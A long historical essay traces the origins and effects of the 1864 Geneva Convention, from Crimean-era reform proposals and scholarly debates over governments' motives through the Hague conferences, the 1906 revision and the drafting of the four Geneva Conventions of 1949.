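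Several people described the problem again during and after the Crimean War, which ended in 1856. In 1855 the Belgian doctor André Uytterhoeven called for reforms to end the neglect of wounded men in most European armies. In 1857 Lucien Baudens, an inspector-general in the French army's medical service, wrote about stretcher-bearers who could not collect the wounded while the firing lasted. Florence Nightingale's work had already helped to transform the British army's medical service.

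Two men then asked for almost exactly what the diplomats later signed. Ferdinando Palasciano, a surgeon from Capua, had served the Bourbon king of Naples at the siege of Messina in 1848, where he treated the wounded of both sides against orders. Only the king's intervention saved him from a firing squad, and he still spent a year in prison. In 1861 he began a series of speeches, the first to an academy in Naples, calling for an international treaty to make the wounded neutral. The Frenchman Henri Arrault published a pamphlet the same year that proposed protecting field hospitals, surgeons and nurses as well as the wounded, with a black flag to mark the hospitals and a white scarf for the doctors. He preferred a contract between sovereigns to a custom because he thought men's generosity was "as volatile and as capricious as their passions".

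Bugnion thinks Palasciano never understood that protecting the wounded is useless unless their doctors are protected too. This seems a little harsh, since Sánchez-Martínez notes that Palasciano supported Arrault's plan for marking both doctors and hospitals. Even if the criticism is fair, it does not apply to Arrault, whose proposal was closer to the Convention than anything in Dunant's book. There was also a working example in the American Civil War, where both sides agreed to treat captured army doctors as neutral. A Paris medical journal reported the agreement in September 1862, two months before Dunant's book was printed.

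### Why none of this produced a treaty

M. Katz, who ran the Italian section of the Red Cross's tracing agency, said in a lecture printed in *In the Red Cross World*, a news column of the movement's review, that the effects of the old agreements ended with the event that had produced them. As long as commanders could make a new agreement before each battle, nobody had much reason to want a general one. The custom broke down in the French Revolution, and people forgot it so completely that the Geneva committee had never heard of it. Löffler, a Prussian army doctor, mentioned the practice without giving details at the conference of October 1863, and people started looking in the archives only after that.

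Governments took the Crimean War as a lesson about their own administration. Nightingale opposed Dunant's societies because they would take on "duties which ought to be performed by the Government of each country" (quoted in *Governing armed conflicts*). An army can hire more surgeons and buy more wagons on its own, but it needs its enemies' agreement to protect those surgeons from capture. Reformers focused on supplies and staff had little reason to seek that agreement.

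Palasciano and Arrault did see that only a treaty would be enough. But they had no organisation behind them, and ministers did not have to answer a speech to a learned academy or a pamphlet on ambulance equipment. Sánchez-Martínez finds that nobody mentioned either man at the October conference, and that the Geneva committee learned of such proposals only afterwards. He thinks the conference succeeded where they had failed because its recommendations came from people of many countries, including serving army doctors, and so looked like the start of an agreement between armies. Bugnion similarly says that Dunant's two ideas would have failed without the rest of the committee.

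By 1862 there were already plenty of proposals. The Crimean War, a larger shock than Solferino by most measures, had not led to a treaty, and neither had Solferino in the three years after the battle. Geneva added a group of people who kept working on the project, a network of contacts from the charity congresses, and a circular that reached every war ministry in Europe.

### Whether governments had their own agenda

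Eyal Benvenisti and Doreen Lustig argue in *Monopolizing war* (2020) that the governments that negotiated treaties and declarations on the laws of war between 1856 and 1874 were more concerned with protecting soldiers from armed civilians than civilians from soldiers. This challenges the usual assumption that the ministries agreed to the 1864 Convention because they shared the campaigners' concern for the victims of war. Wars in this period were becoming national causes, and volunteers might take up arms for their country even when its government wanted to stop. The rulers of the main powers feared that such people would turn their weapons to revolution, or, in the phrase the article quotes, that war would put "a gun on the shoulder of every socialist". By writing the rules themselves, governments could claim to be the only bodies entitled to regulate war.

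Benvenisti and Lustig wrote in *Taming Democracy* (2017), an earlier draft of their article, that the humanitarian narrative "does not withstand scrutiny". In the published article they only challenge it, and they grant that private campaigners were an important catalyst.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from after 1864. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 and the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that briefly held the city in 1871, made the fear of armed citizens most acute. These events formed the background to the declaration that governments negotiated in Brussels in 1874, but they came too late to explain the 1864 Convention. The Convention's text does not fit the argument well either. The only civilians it deals with are those who help the wounded, and it rewards them.

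The international lawyer Jochen von Bernstorff (2020) disputed the whole argument in *Is IHL a Sham?* (IHL is international humanitarian law). He argued that European governments did not see these projects primarily as a defence against revolution at home. Most of the interests that shaped the Brussels text, he thought, concerned military advantage and foreign policy. He was also sceptical of a recent fashion for explaining international law by the domestic politics of one or two powerful states.

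In their rejoinder, *Beyond the 'Sham' Critique and the Narrative of Humanitarianism*, Benvenisti and Lustig deny that they ever called the law a sham. They argue that a theory on which law simply serves the powerful cannot explain why governments turned to treaties when they did. They also reject the line between domestic and foreign concerns. Twice in the Franco-Prussian War, nationalist fighters refused to accept a surrender, which is both a domestic and a foreign problem for a government. This argument is convincing for the 1870s.

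In their rejoinder, Benvenisti and Lustig object that von Bernstorff lumps together four separate events, but they concede that Geneva was the last time in the nineteenth century that activists could set the agenda for the laws of war. From 1868 governments acted first and kept campaigners out of the drafting. On this account, the Convention helped make governments want control, and their argument does not explain why governments signed it.

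Governments did show some wish for control in 1864. France refused to have volunteers named in the text, and the Prussian authorities gave the relief work to the Knights of St John, an order of nobles who had already helped the army's wounded, and put it under the army's orders. Governments shaped the terms to suit themselves, but there is little sign that they wanted a treaty in order to gain control.

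### Controlling one's own army

Benvenisti has also proposed a different motive, together with Amichai Cohen. *War as Governance* (Benvenisti and Cohen 2013) treats a government as an employer that cannot see what its employees are doing. Soldiers at the front may loot or kill more than the government wants, and commanders depend on their subordinates for news. An international rule helps because victims, neutral states and the Red Cross can report breaches that the government's own officers would have hidden. The theory predicts that governments will care more about rules for land war, where there are witnesses, than for war at sea, where few victims survive to complain. That fits the failure of the 1868 articles on naval war.

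This motive is harder to find in 1863 and 1864. The Convention did not appoint anyone to receive complaints, and the doctors who complained of neglect were complaining about their own supply departments. Neither historian describes a minister who wanted a treaty because he distrusted his troops. The theory may better explain why governments later kept and extended such rules.

### What the rules cost, and who wanted them

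Whatever their motives, governments gave up very little. The published version of the same article, *War is governance*, stresses that the Convention put no onerous duties on governments or armies, though it wrongly describes the main duty as admitting Red Cross volunteers to the battlefield. The Convention never mentions them. The Lieber Institute's *Gravitational Points of the 19th Century Law of War* calls the treaty a kind of minimum, with ten summary articles and many gaps. An army lost almost nothing by returning a captured surgeon, and it could hope to get its own surgeons back. In 1866 the Prussian army cared for wounded Austrians without demanding the same in return, which suggests that the duties were light.

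The 1864 rules placed only a small burden on governments, though some officers objected even to neutral status for army doctors, according to Sánchez-Martínez. This can explain why governments put up little resistance, but not why they signed in 1864. The same rules would have been just as easy to accept in 1857, when Baudens described the problem, but nobody signed anything then.

In *Rules of War and Wars of Rules*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore argues that states' interests and the practical usefulness of the rules do not fully explain why states adopted them. She sees war as a cultural institution with its own changing ideas about the right way to fight. In her account, the Red Cross succeeded by appealing to those ideas, and governments came to want rules they had not wanted before, even though the principles behind them threatened state sovereignty.

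The view that private campaigners changed what governments wanted fits the timing better than the other explanations do. Between 1862 and 1864, the burden of the rules and the dangers of battle stayed the same, but people's opinions changed. Army doctors who went to Geneva as observers came home as advocates. But this view leaves out the government doctors who influenced the committee. Without one of them, Basting, neutrality would not have been discussed at all.

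### Fear of the next war

Fear of a coming war may have contributed as much to the 1864 Convention as the memory of Solferino. Sánchez-Martínez surveyed the European press of the 1850s and 1860s and found a general conviction that a great war was about to break out. Dunant shared this conviction in an apocalyptic form. According to the Dutch officer van de Velde, he said in August 1863 that his committees would prepare for "the big world-war of which the Prophets are speaking". Prussia was strengthening its army under Bismarck, and its military authorities' interest in the project surprised Dunant.

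Such a fear helps explain why war ministers read a circular about field hospitals, but it was already years old, so it does not explain why the treaty came in 1864. Nor was it enough to make governments accept a large concession, since Napoleon III's plan to limit military spending failed in the same period. If the fear did move governments, the Convention was partly a response to a disaster that had not yet happened. Bugnion calls the Convention the first treaty that states adopted in peacetime to protect the victims of future wars.

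The war ministers worried about being left out, and even the four governments that sent nobody in October 1863 wrote to apologise. But sending an observer did not bind a state, so this worry explains the attendance in 1863 much better than the twelve signatures in 1864.

### Without the battle, and without the book

If the armies had missed each other on 24 June 1859, the Italian war would probably have gone on, with long sieges and perhaps another great battle. Dunant would still have been looking for the emperor, and there is a fair chance that he would have come across crowds of neglected wounded men elsewhere in northern Italy. Nobody can say whether he would have stopped to help, or written about it three years later. So the battle itself mattered less than the campaign, which mattered mainly because Dunant was there.

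If the battle had happened but Dunant had not written his book, there would almost certainly have been no committee in 1863 and no Geneva Convention in 1864. The suffering at Solferino led to no proposal that reached governments in the three years after the battle. Arrault may have had the Italian campaign in mind in 1861, but Palasciano's conviction went back to Messina. Moynier recalled that until he read the book, only Dunant had thought of such an institution.

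Without Solferino, a treaty might still have come later. Army doctors wanted one, and two more large wars followed, in 1866 and 1870. Organised charity was also spreading independently of the battle. *The relations between the Holy See and the Red Cross* (2025) describes it as central to organised society by the 1860s, with societies and committees multiplying. In 1874 governments met in Brussels to discuss the laws of war in general, and they could have taken up the treatment of the wounded there.

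Without Solferino, a binding treaty might not have come soon. Europe had gone more than sixty years since the last agreement on Gurlt's list without replacing the old custom. The Brussels conference produced only a declaration, and it was not independent of Dunant. Benvenisti and Lustig note that the Russian invitation followed a proposal by a French society for prisoners of war with which he was associated. The odds of a binding general treaty on the wounded by 1880 seem about even, rising to very likely by the early twentieth century.

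A treaty made without Solferino would probably have protected surgeons and hospitals, which governments wanted most. It might well have protected the wounded too, since it was an army doctor, Landa, who had insisted on this at Geneva. A permanent private committee, independent of every government and ready to act in the next war, is much harder to imagine without Dunant and Moynier.

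## What the 1864 Convention led to, up to 1907

Twelve states signed the Convention of August 1864, but two of the largest military powers, Austria and Russia, did not. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz in Bohemia, and the retreating Austrian medical staff left their wounded for Prussian doctors to treat. Segesser (2020), in *Plus pragmatique que visionnaire*, links this experience to the decisions of Austria, Bavaria, Hesse, Russia and Portugal to join. By the time France and Prussia went to war in July 1870, all the European great powers had accepted the Convention's ten articles.

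### The test of 1870 and 1871

Gustave Moynier, by now president of the Geneva committee, had published a long study of the Convention earlier that year. He expected governments to observe it and thought wars between whole peoples were becoming less likely. Within months, such a war was under way. After the Germans captured Napoleon III at Sedan in September, the new French republic called the nation to arms, and irregular fighters known as francs-tireurs ("free shooters") began attacking German troops behind the front.

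After the Franco-Prussian War, Moynier gathered what eyewitnesses and pamphleteers had reported about the 1864 Convention and published it in 1873 as *La Convention de Genève pendant la guerre franco-allemande*. He left most of his sources unnamed and acknowledged that some of the stories might be false. He also had an obvious interest in finding that the treaty had worked. But he lists many specific failures, which makes his account more believable than simple praise would have been.

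He blamed most breaches on ignorance. The relief committee in Berlin had printed 80,000 copies of the Convention in two languages, with a short explanation, for the German army. Nobody did the same in France, and French writers admitted that even their army's doctors and generals did not know the treaty. Hardly anyone in the French army wore the red cross armband at the start of the campaign, apparently in part because some doctors thought it cowardly. Diplomats had considered this problem in 1868 but left out a promise to teach the Convention to soldiers because the duty seemed too obvious to need stating.

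Later, too many people wore the red cross armband. Butchers and bakers had it in Dole, and twelve-year-old children in Metz. Looters put it on to rob the dead. According to a Swiss doctor, retreating francs-tireurs pulled armbands out of their pockets to escape pursuit. Some members of a 300-person Irish ambulance that landed at Le Havre fought in the defence of Châteaudun. One Prussian general told the head of a French volunteer ambulance that the abuse had made him suspicious of the sign. This was a serious failure, because the red cross protects a doctor only if the enemy trusts it.

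Some of the rules also failed in practice. Article 3 required an army to return captured medical staff through its outposts. But a surgeon who had spent weeks behind enemy lines had seen where the troops were, so commanders often sent ambulances home by long and expensive detours. Moynier conceded this broke the letter of the treaty, and thought the drafters had not understood the difficulty. British and French volunteers believed the Convention let them move freely among the armies, although its text did not cover them.

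Soldiers on both sides killed some doctors and orderlies, but Moynier judged that they had generally respected medical staff. He concluded that the Convention had come through its test victorious and that many more men would have suffered and died without it, though nobody measured the difference. His view has some French support. At the end of August 1870 the French foreign ministry threatened to renounce the Convention unless the Prussians changed their conduct, but Segesser found that by 12 September the French relief society in Paris was praising the way the Germans observed it.

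Compliance with the Convention in later wars varied by army. Articles of War's *The 1892 Conferences on the Law of War published by Antoine Pillet* (2025) summarises the lectures of a French jurist who taught army officers. He thought Russia scrupulously respected the Convention in its 1877 war against the Ottoman Empire, but the Ottoman Empire did not. He also considered the 1885 war between Serbia and Bulgaria a good example of compliance.

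The war of 1870 changed Moynier's mind about enforcement. He had trusted public indignation to deter offenders, as the Swiss website Legal Anthology explains, and had hoped that states would punish breaches under their own laws. In 1872 he proposed an international tribunal of neutral judges, which would try accused individuals when a state complained. Prussia and Switzerland were unenthusiastic. Several jurists admired the plan but doubted that states would give up so much sovereignty. Moynier put it aside, and when he proposed a milder commission of inquiry in 1893, he met the same objection. The shock of the war had produced a clear proposal and a well-connected sponsor, but no law followed for more than a century, until states agreed to create the International Criminal Court in 1998.

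### How the committee became a go-between

The committee's members had expected to disperse once governments adopted the treaty, but they met 85 times between July 1870 and the end of April 1871. They opened an agency in Basel that forwarded letters, relief parcels and news of prisoners. An international Red Cross conference had provided a basis for the agency in an 1869 resolution.

The committee did not want to look after healthy prisoners because it feared losing sight of the wounded, but the agency ended up serving them anyway. According to the ICRC, the committee insisted in a circular to the national societies that it had done so only because it could not separate the sick and wounded from the rest.

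The war also kept the committee Swiss. Before 1870 its members had favoured admitting people from the national societies and had taken the first steps, but national hatreds after the war ended that plan. This probably preserved the committee's usefulness, since one with French and German members could hardly have carried messages between France and Germany. Nobody seems to have designed it as a neutral intermediary. *The Red Cross Movement*, a recent scholarly collection, notes that neutrality took time to gain acceptance as a principle of the movement, and it is not among the four principles that Moynier suggested in 1875. The committee remained tiny, with ten members in August 1914, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

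### What the ten articles did not cover

Much of what horrified people in 1870 and 1871 broke no rule in the Convention, which did not cover shelling a town, as the Germans did at Strasbourg, or burning houses to punish resistance.

Governments tried to extend the 1864 Convention in 1868 with Additional Articles that covered war at sea and the duties and pay of captured medical staff. The articles never came into force, but France and the German states followed them provisionally in 1870, as did Spain and the United States in 1898. Moynier reported, however, that neither side in 1870 took much notice of the clause on pay. It took until 1899 for governments to adopt a separate convention adapting the principles of 1864 to war at sea.

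A harder question was who had the right to fight. A soldier who surrendered became a prisoner, but an army could shoot civilians as criminals if they attacked it. The French government said that francs-tireurs were soldiers. Bismarck's answer, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, was that only men recognisable as soldiers at rifle range could count as such. He objected that the blue blouse many francs-tireurs wore was ordinary French dress, and that they could remove their arm badges at any moment. German reprisals were harsh. Count Waldersee, an aide to the Prussian king, wrote in his diary that it was more humane to end the war by burning houses than by killing innocent soldiers.

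### The Lieber Code

The rules on these subjects come mostly from what is now usually called the Lieber Code, which the government issued to the Union army in April 1863 as General Orders No. 100. Francis Lieber, who drafted it, was a Prussian-born professor at Columbia University in New York. He had been wounded in the neck and left for dead in the Waterloo campaign of 1815. During the American Civil War two of his sons fought for the North, and a third died fighting for the South. In the summer of 1862 General Henry Halleck, commander of the Union armies, asked him to write about guerrillas, because Confederate irregulars were attacking Union troops in occupied territory. Lieber then drafted the Code as a general set of instructions on the laws of war.

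Solferino could not have influenced how the project began, because Lieber wrote the essay on guerrillas months before Dunant's book was printed in November 1862, and he took the essay's subject from the war around him. The Code covered prisoners, occupied territory, poison and spies, among other subjects. It forbade cruelty for its own sake but allowed much that military necessity required. A commander could even refuse to take prisoners when his unit's survival was at stake.

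The Code also covered the care of wounded soldiers, the main subject of the Geneva Convention. Article 79 required army doctors to treat captured wounded enemies as well as they could, and under Article 53 captured surgeons and nurses were not prisoners of war unless the commander had a reason to keep them. One army had therefore adopted weaker versions of the Convention's central rules on its own, sixteen months before diplomats signed it. But the Code was one government's order to its own soldiers, so no other army had to follow it.

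Most European governments ignored the Lieber Code. Holquist shows in *The Laws of War* that it reached them through two scholars. Johann Caspar Bluntschli, a Swiss jurist at Heidelberg and a friend of Lieber's, translated it into German in 1866. Fedor Martens, a young Russian student of international law, read it in one of Bluntschli's books and later attended his lectures. In 1872 Martens wrote to the Russian war minister, Dmitrii Miliutin, proposing an international conference to draw up a code for land warfare. He argued that such a code was practical because the Americans had already used one.

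### From Brussels to The Hague

Russia called the conference, which met in Brussels in 1874 to discuss a draft by Martens. Holquist gives three reasons for the Russian initiative. The government was proud of having secured a ban on exploding bullets in 1868, the brutality of the Franco-Prussian War had shocked Europe, and Martens had the American precedent to offer. So the shock of 1870 mattered, but the Russian government already wanted a leading part in this field and Martens had a model ready.

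The Brussels delegates agreed on much of the text but not on armed civilians. Article 9 gave militias and volunteers the rights of soldiers on four conditions: a responsible commander, a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, weapons carried openly and obedience to the laws of war. Article 10 extended those rights to people who took up arms spontaneously as an invader approached. Neither article protected people who rose up after the enemy had occupied their district. Small states such as Belgium had small armies and might have to rely on their citizens, so they could not accept that patriots would face execution. The large states expected to be the invaders and did not want people they could not identify shooting at their troops. No government accepted the text as binding, and the Lieber Institute names this dispute as the main obstacle.

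Lawyers continued to draw on the draft. Moynier helped to found the Institute of International Law in 1873, and *The role of Gustave Moynier in the founding of the Institute* (2010) connects him with the manual on land war that it published in 1880. The Institute's members thought a treaty premature and offered the manual to governments as a basis for their own military law. The men working on the two bodies of law therefore knew each other, though they did not always agree, and Lieber had been one of the firmest opponents of Moynier's tribunal.

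In 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mouravieff, invited governments to discuss limiting the growth of their armies. He cited the cost of armaments, but the response was so sceptical that he had to add other topics, according to 1914-1918-online's *International Law and the Laws of War* (2014). Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899. They did no more than express a wish for arms limits, but they adopted a treaty with regulations on land warfare that followed the Brussels draft closely. This fits Kingdon's model of policy windows well, because the draft had been ready for 25 years and the window opened for an unrelated reason. The Franco-Prussian War had shaped the contents of the Hague Regulations, but it had ended 28 years earlier, so it is hard to call them a reaction to it.

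The same dispute again nearly caused the negotiations to fail. Belgium and the Netherlands wanted a right to resist occupation, while Germany wanted to outlaw all armed resistance by civilians. Martens, now a senior Russian delegate, found a compromise. The preamble declared that in cases the rules did not cover, people were still protected by principles drawn from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity, and the requirements of the public conscience".

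This passage, the Martens clause, allowed both sides to sign because it left the question undecided. Lawyers have since used it more broadly, to argue that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. In practice the question was still open in 1914. Segesser notes that memories of the francs-tireurs of 1870 played a major part in the German army's atrocities against civilians in Belgium and northern France that year.

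A second Hague conference, with 44 states, revised the regulations in 1907 and made a state that violated them liable to pay compensation. But the treaty applied to a war only if every country fighting in it had accepted it, so as more states joined a conflict, the chance grew that none of them would be bound.

### The 1906 revision

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 did not rewrite the law on the wounded. Article 21 of their regulations simply referred armies to the Geneva Convention, as the Brussels draft had done. The Geneva committee wanted to keep control of any revision, and the conference recorded a wish that Switzerland should call a separate meeting. It took place in Geneva in June 1906. Many of the changes answer complaints that Moynier had listed 33 years earlier:

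| Trouble in 1870–71 | Rule of 1906 |
|---|---|
| Soldiers and doctors did not know the Convention | Governments must teach it to their troops |
| Anyone could make an armband | The army issues and stamps it, and staff without uniform carry an identity certificate |
| Captured medical staff had to return through the outposts | They return at a time and by a route that military needs allow |
| Captors neglected the pay of medical staff | The captor pays them at the rates of its own army |
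| Volunteers wrongly thought that the treaty covered them | Members of recognised societies share the army's protection if they serve under military law |
| The treaty set no penalties | Governments must seek laws against robbing or mistreating the wounded |

The new text also stated that armies must respect the wounded as well as care for them. Pillet had found it astonishing that the 1864 text did not expressly forbid attacking them. In other ways the revision was less generous, since experience had shown governments which rules they did not want as well as which would work. It dropped the duty to send home prisoners too badly hurt to fight again, and it replaced the 1864 rewards for civilians who took in wounded men with favours that commanders could choose to grant.

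The emblem remained a problem because the Ottoman Empire regarded the red cross as a Christian symbol and had used a red crescent since its war with Russia in 1877. Its enemies accepted the crescent one war at a time, but the Geneva Convention did not recognise it until 1929.

### Relief societies in national service

The volunteers finally gained a place in the law by becoming part of the army. According to Jeff Keshen's review of *Champions of Charity*, the book's author, the historian John Hutchinson, called this "militarized charity" and saw it as the central problem. He argued that governments, beginning with Prussia in the 1860s, built the national societies into their military planning. Volunteers who had worn armbands on civilian clothes later wore full uniforms and trained like soldiers. He also argued that the societies made wars easier to pursue by taking over part of the medical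 cost, as Florence Nightingale had feared.

Later research supports much of this description. *The Red Cross Movement* agrees that most national societies existed chiefly to supplement army medical departments and became "crucial cogs in the war machines of many states". The historian Rebecca Gill traced how British voluntary aid developed into a paramilitary emergency service, and found that rivalry within it led Britain to insist on the 1906 revision. In 1867 Moynier and his colleague Appia opposed state funding for the societies, to protect their independence, but by 1873 Moynier thought that close state supervision would solve most of the difficulties the societies had caused.

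Keshen calls the book a superior study but finds it at times too eager to debunk, and points out that Hutchinson admits the Red Cross eased the suffering of countless soldiers. The stronger claim, that relief work helped governments to wage war, is difficult to test. Testing it would require evidence that some government would have avoided or shortened a war if it had had to pay for more nurses, and medical costs were a small part of the cost of a war. The claim that the Red Cross lost an earlier independence is also doubtful, because the conference of October 1863 had already put volunteers on the battlefield under army command.

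### Who was left out

The treaties covered wars between states that recognised one another as "civilised", and a state proved it was civilised partly by accepting them. The treaties therefore did not protect most people under colonial rule. While diplomats were refining the rules, the United States was fighting Filipino rebels, and German troops were waging a war of extermination against the Herero and Nama in what is now Namibia. The imperial powers called such wars internal matters. At The Hague in 1907 the Chinese delegate, Lou Tseng-Tsiang, asked for a definition of war, but the other delegates ignored him. He had in mind the foreign invasion of China in 1900, which the invaders called an "expedition".

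The law also did not cover civil wars unless a government chose to recognise the rebels as belligerents. This is odd, because Lieber had written his code for a civil war.

### Two lines of descent

The ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino* calls the committee "the chief driving force" behind humanitarian law up to the First World War. That description is fair for the law on the wounded. The protection of hospitals and medical staff, the red cross emblem, the naval convention of 1899 and the revision of 1906 all come directly from the 1864 Convention's ten articles, and the committee worked for most of them.

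The rules on occupation, lawful fighters and methods of attack developed separately, from Lieber through Bluntschli and Martens to Brussels and The Hague. Holquist gives Russia the most prominent role in that development. The Geneva Convention may have made a written treaty on land war a more familiar idea, but the precedent Martens presented to his minister was American. Without the Geneva Convention, the Hague Regulations would probably have been much the same, except that they would have had their own section on the wounded.

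The 1864 Convention covered prisoners of war only if they were wounded. The first binding general rules on the treatment of healthy prisoners were the Hague regulations of 1899, which required belligerents to set up information offices for prisoners and admit relief societies to the camps. The Geneva committee's agency at Basel had already done similar work in 1870. In 1929, governments adopted a separate Geneva convention on prisoners that built on the Hague rules and on the committee's work in the First World War.

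## The four Conventions of 1949 and the Second World War

On 12 August 1949, four years after the Second World War ended, governments adopted the four Geneva Conventions that are still the core of humanitarian law. This case fits the claim that catastrophe makes law better than any other. In *Preparing for War*, the historian Boyd van Dijk (2022) recounts that the conference's Swiss president, Max Petitpierre, told the delegates at its opening that April that millions of civilians who had died in the concentration camps had summoned them. But three of the four treaties replaced older ones, and the fourth had existed as a draft since 1934.

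### What existed before 1939

In July 1929, governments adopted two conventions in Geneva, one on prisoners of war and one updating the rules on wounded soldiers, last revised in 1906. The ICRC later credited the prisoners' convention with safeguarding the lives of millions during the Second World War. That is plausible for British, American and French prisoners in German camps, but more than three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, and Germany used this as a reason to ignore it.

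Neither treaty protected civilians, although the First World War had shown that they needed protection. Almost every country in that war had restricted or interned enemy nationals living on its territory, and armies had bombarded towns to break morale. The Hague Regulations of 1907 gave some basic protection to people under occupation and prohibited attacks on undefended towns, but they did little else for civilians. In the early 1920s a special ICRC commission concluded that "the civilian" did not exist in international law.

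The legal scholar Sarina Landefeld (2025), in *Inter-war interactions in the development of the protection of civilians*, used the ICRC's archives to show how this commission's project shrank. In 1921 the ICRC had wanted to protect deportees, evacuees and refugees as well as interned civilians. The commission knew too little law to draft rules alone, so it asked for help from the International Law Association, a professional body already working on what it called civilian prisoners of war. The association's 1924 draft treated an interned civilian, such as a German waiter in London, as a kind of captured soldier who should have similar rights. The ICRC gradually accepted this narrower approach. The commission's president, Edmond Boissier, proposed broader protection based on the rights of non-combatants, but his colleagues did not take it up.

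Governments were unenthusiastic even about the narrow version, and France was the main opponent. The ICRC feared that pushing for it would endanger the treaty on prisoners, which was further advanced, so it postponed work on protecting civilians until after 1929. The 1929 conference recommended an "exhaustive study" of a convention on enemy civilians, according to the text of its final act in WW2DB's *The Geneva Convention*.

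The ICRC presented its draft to a Red Cross conference in Tokyo in October 1934. The ICRC's *Projet de convention concernant la condition et la protection des civils* (1934) explained that the war of 1914–18 had turned the civilian into an enemy whom no treaty protected. The Tokyo draft dealt mainly with internment and extended the rules on prisoners of war to internees by analogy. It added little to the Hague Regulations' rules on occupied territory. It covered only people of enemy nationality, so it would have given German Jews no protection from their own government.

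Governments' reluctance had repeatedly delayed a diplomatic conference, but in June 1939 the Swiss government announced that it would hold one early in 1940. Experts had already prepared for its agenda by working on revisions of the conventions on the wounded and on war at sea, and on a plan for hospital zones. The war then made the conference impossible.

Without the Second World War, governments might well have adopted a modest treaty on interned civilians in 1940, since they had agreed on prisoners in 1929. They would probably not have accepted detailed duties for occupying armies. More than twenty years after the First World War, that war had led only to a draft of the law for civilians and a date for a meeting.

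### From the 1945 memorandum to the conference

According to the ICRC's chronology of the drafting, the organization sent out a memorandum on 15 February 1945, before the war had ended, announcing consultations on protecting civilians and asking governments and national Red Cross societies for documents. The national societies met in Geneva in 1946, and government experts followed in 1947. A Red Cross conference in Stockholm approved draft conventions in August 1948, which became the working texts for the diplomats.

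The drafters began from the pre-war material. Jean Pictet, a young ICRC lawyer, led the new team, with help from members of the old civilian commission. In 1946 the ICRC still preferred a single convention for prisoners and civilians, and in 1947 it again proposed applying the prisoners' rules to internees by analogy. Landefeld traces the final treaty's narrow definition of a protected civilian partly to these pre-war habits.

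The Soviet Union stayed away from the preparatory meetings. It had quarrelled with the ICRC for years, and Western diplomats did not know whether it would attend the conference. On the night of 15 April 1949, six days before the opening, Moscow announced that it would come, according to van Dijk's article *The Great Humanitarian* (2019).

Negotiations lasted almost four months and nearly failed several times. Van Dijk found that the British delegation seriously considered walking out over bombing, the treatment of partisans and the death penalty in occupied territory. The British and American governments thought about not signing the convention on civilians, and the ICRC sometimes considered dropping it to keep the great powers in the negotiations.

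### What the four Conventions protect

- **The First Convention** protects wounded and sick soldiers on land, together with the medical staff and hospitals that care for them. It descends directly from the ten articles of 1864.
- **The Second Convention** gives similar protection to wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces at sea.
- **The Third Convention** protects prisoners of war, in 143 articles where the 1929 text had 97.
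- **The Fourth Convention** protects civilians who find themselves in the hands of an enemy state, either on its territory or under its occupation. It prohibits torture, hostage-taking, collective punishment and deportation from occupied territory, and it regulates internment in detail.

The Third Convention also settled part of the dispute between small and large states at Brussels and The Hague. Captured members of an organised resistance movement now counted as prisoners of war, even if they had fought in occupied territory, provided that they wore a recognisable sign and met the other conditions of the Brussels draft. Few underground movements could do this. The small states had failed to win even this limited protection before Germany occupied most of Europe, and gained it four years after the occupation ended.

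All four treaties oblige states to look for people accused of the worst violations and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. This is much weaker than the international tribunal Moynier proposed in 1872, because it relies on national courts.

Article 3 is the same in each Convention, so lawyers call it Common Article 3. It is the only article the drafters wrote for civil wars, or, in its words, armed conflict "not of an international character". Both the government and the rebels must treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. The article forbids murder, torture, hostage-taking and punishment without a proper trial. The ICRC may offer its services, but no one has to accept them. To reassure governments, the drafters added that applying these rules does not change the legal status of the parties, so rebels gain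 no recognition from it.

Contemporaries called this provision "revolutionary" and a "legal heresy". Greenman, in *Common Article 3 at 70*, argues that it was less novel than this suggests, since international law already imposed some duties on rebels and applied to civil wars when a government recognised its opponents as belligerents. From 1949, protection no longer depended on that recognition.

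### Pictet's account and van Dijk's

Pictet did more than anyone to shape how lawyers remember the conference. He described its work in journals and newspapers after 1949, and between 1952 and 1959 he edited the ICRC's official *Commentary* on the four treaties, which courts and armies still consult. In his account, the delegates extended protection to ever more victims of war, continuing a humanitarian tradition that began with Dunant. Swiss writers had traced that tradition to Solferino even before the conference opened. The official version has changed little since. In announcing its new commentary on the Fourth Convention, published in October 2025, the ICRC wrote that states had drafted the treaty after the war, when the international community "vowed to set limits on warfare".

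Van Dijk calls this a foundation myth. Historians could not use the ICRC's archives freely until the 1990s, and many relied on a commentary that former ICRC drafters had written. He also worked in government archives, and found delegates who were thinking about their next wars at least as much as the last one. The French wanted rights for resistance fighters because they had just been under German occupation, but they did not want those rights to apply in Indochina, where they were fighting a brutal colonial war. American delegates disliked any discussion of bombing because they expected to need it against the Soviet Union. The Soviets wanted rules for civil wars but said nothing about the insurgencies they were crushing in Ukraine and the Baltic states.

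His best evidence concerns rules that, on the usual account, the war should have produced but did not. The British accepted indiscriminate bombing despite the Blitz, and some countries that Germany had occupied refused to ban the death penalty. The most painful example is the Holocaust. Pictet's team discussed whether the Fourth Convention should protect people persecuted by their own government, as Germany had persecuted its Jewish citizens. Van Dijk reports in a blog post for the ICRC that the organisation decided against it. Its former president Max Huber explained that the ICRC could act successfully only where states had reciprocal interests, and a state had nothing to gain from others by sparing its own citizens. The Convention therefore would not have protected the victims whom Petitpierre had invoked most directly if they were German nationals in Germany.

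This is a strong objection to the idea that the war dictated what the treaties said. It does not show that the war was unimportant, nor does van Dijk claim so. He accepts that delegates had to look responsive when victims of occupation demanded a ban on hostage-taking, and that no one could ignore the standards set at the Nuremberg trials. A contemporary account supports a mixed explanation. In a special report of September 1949, a month after the conference, the ICRC lawyer Claude Pilloud judged that the Cold War, the decline of the European empires and other changes in world politics had each played an "enormous role".

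Van Dijk also claims that fear of war helped the conference to succeed, which the usual story does not account for. Some delegates expected an invasion, and a government that expects to be occupied has a practical interest in limiting what the occupier can do. Fear of the next war may have helped in 1864 as well.

### How Britain and France came to accept Common Article 3

Other conflicts influenced the rules on civil war more than the Second World War did. The ICRC had secured a Red Cross resolution on the subject in 1921, and governments had often refused its help in internal conflicts since then. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla (2020) argues that the memory of the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 was decisive for the small European and Latin American states that wanted such rules in 1949.

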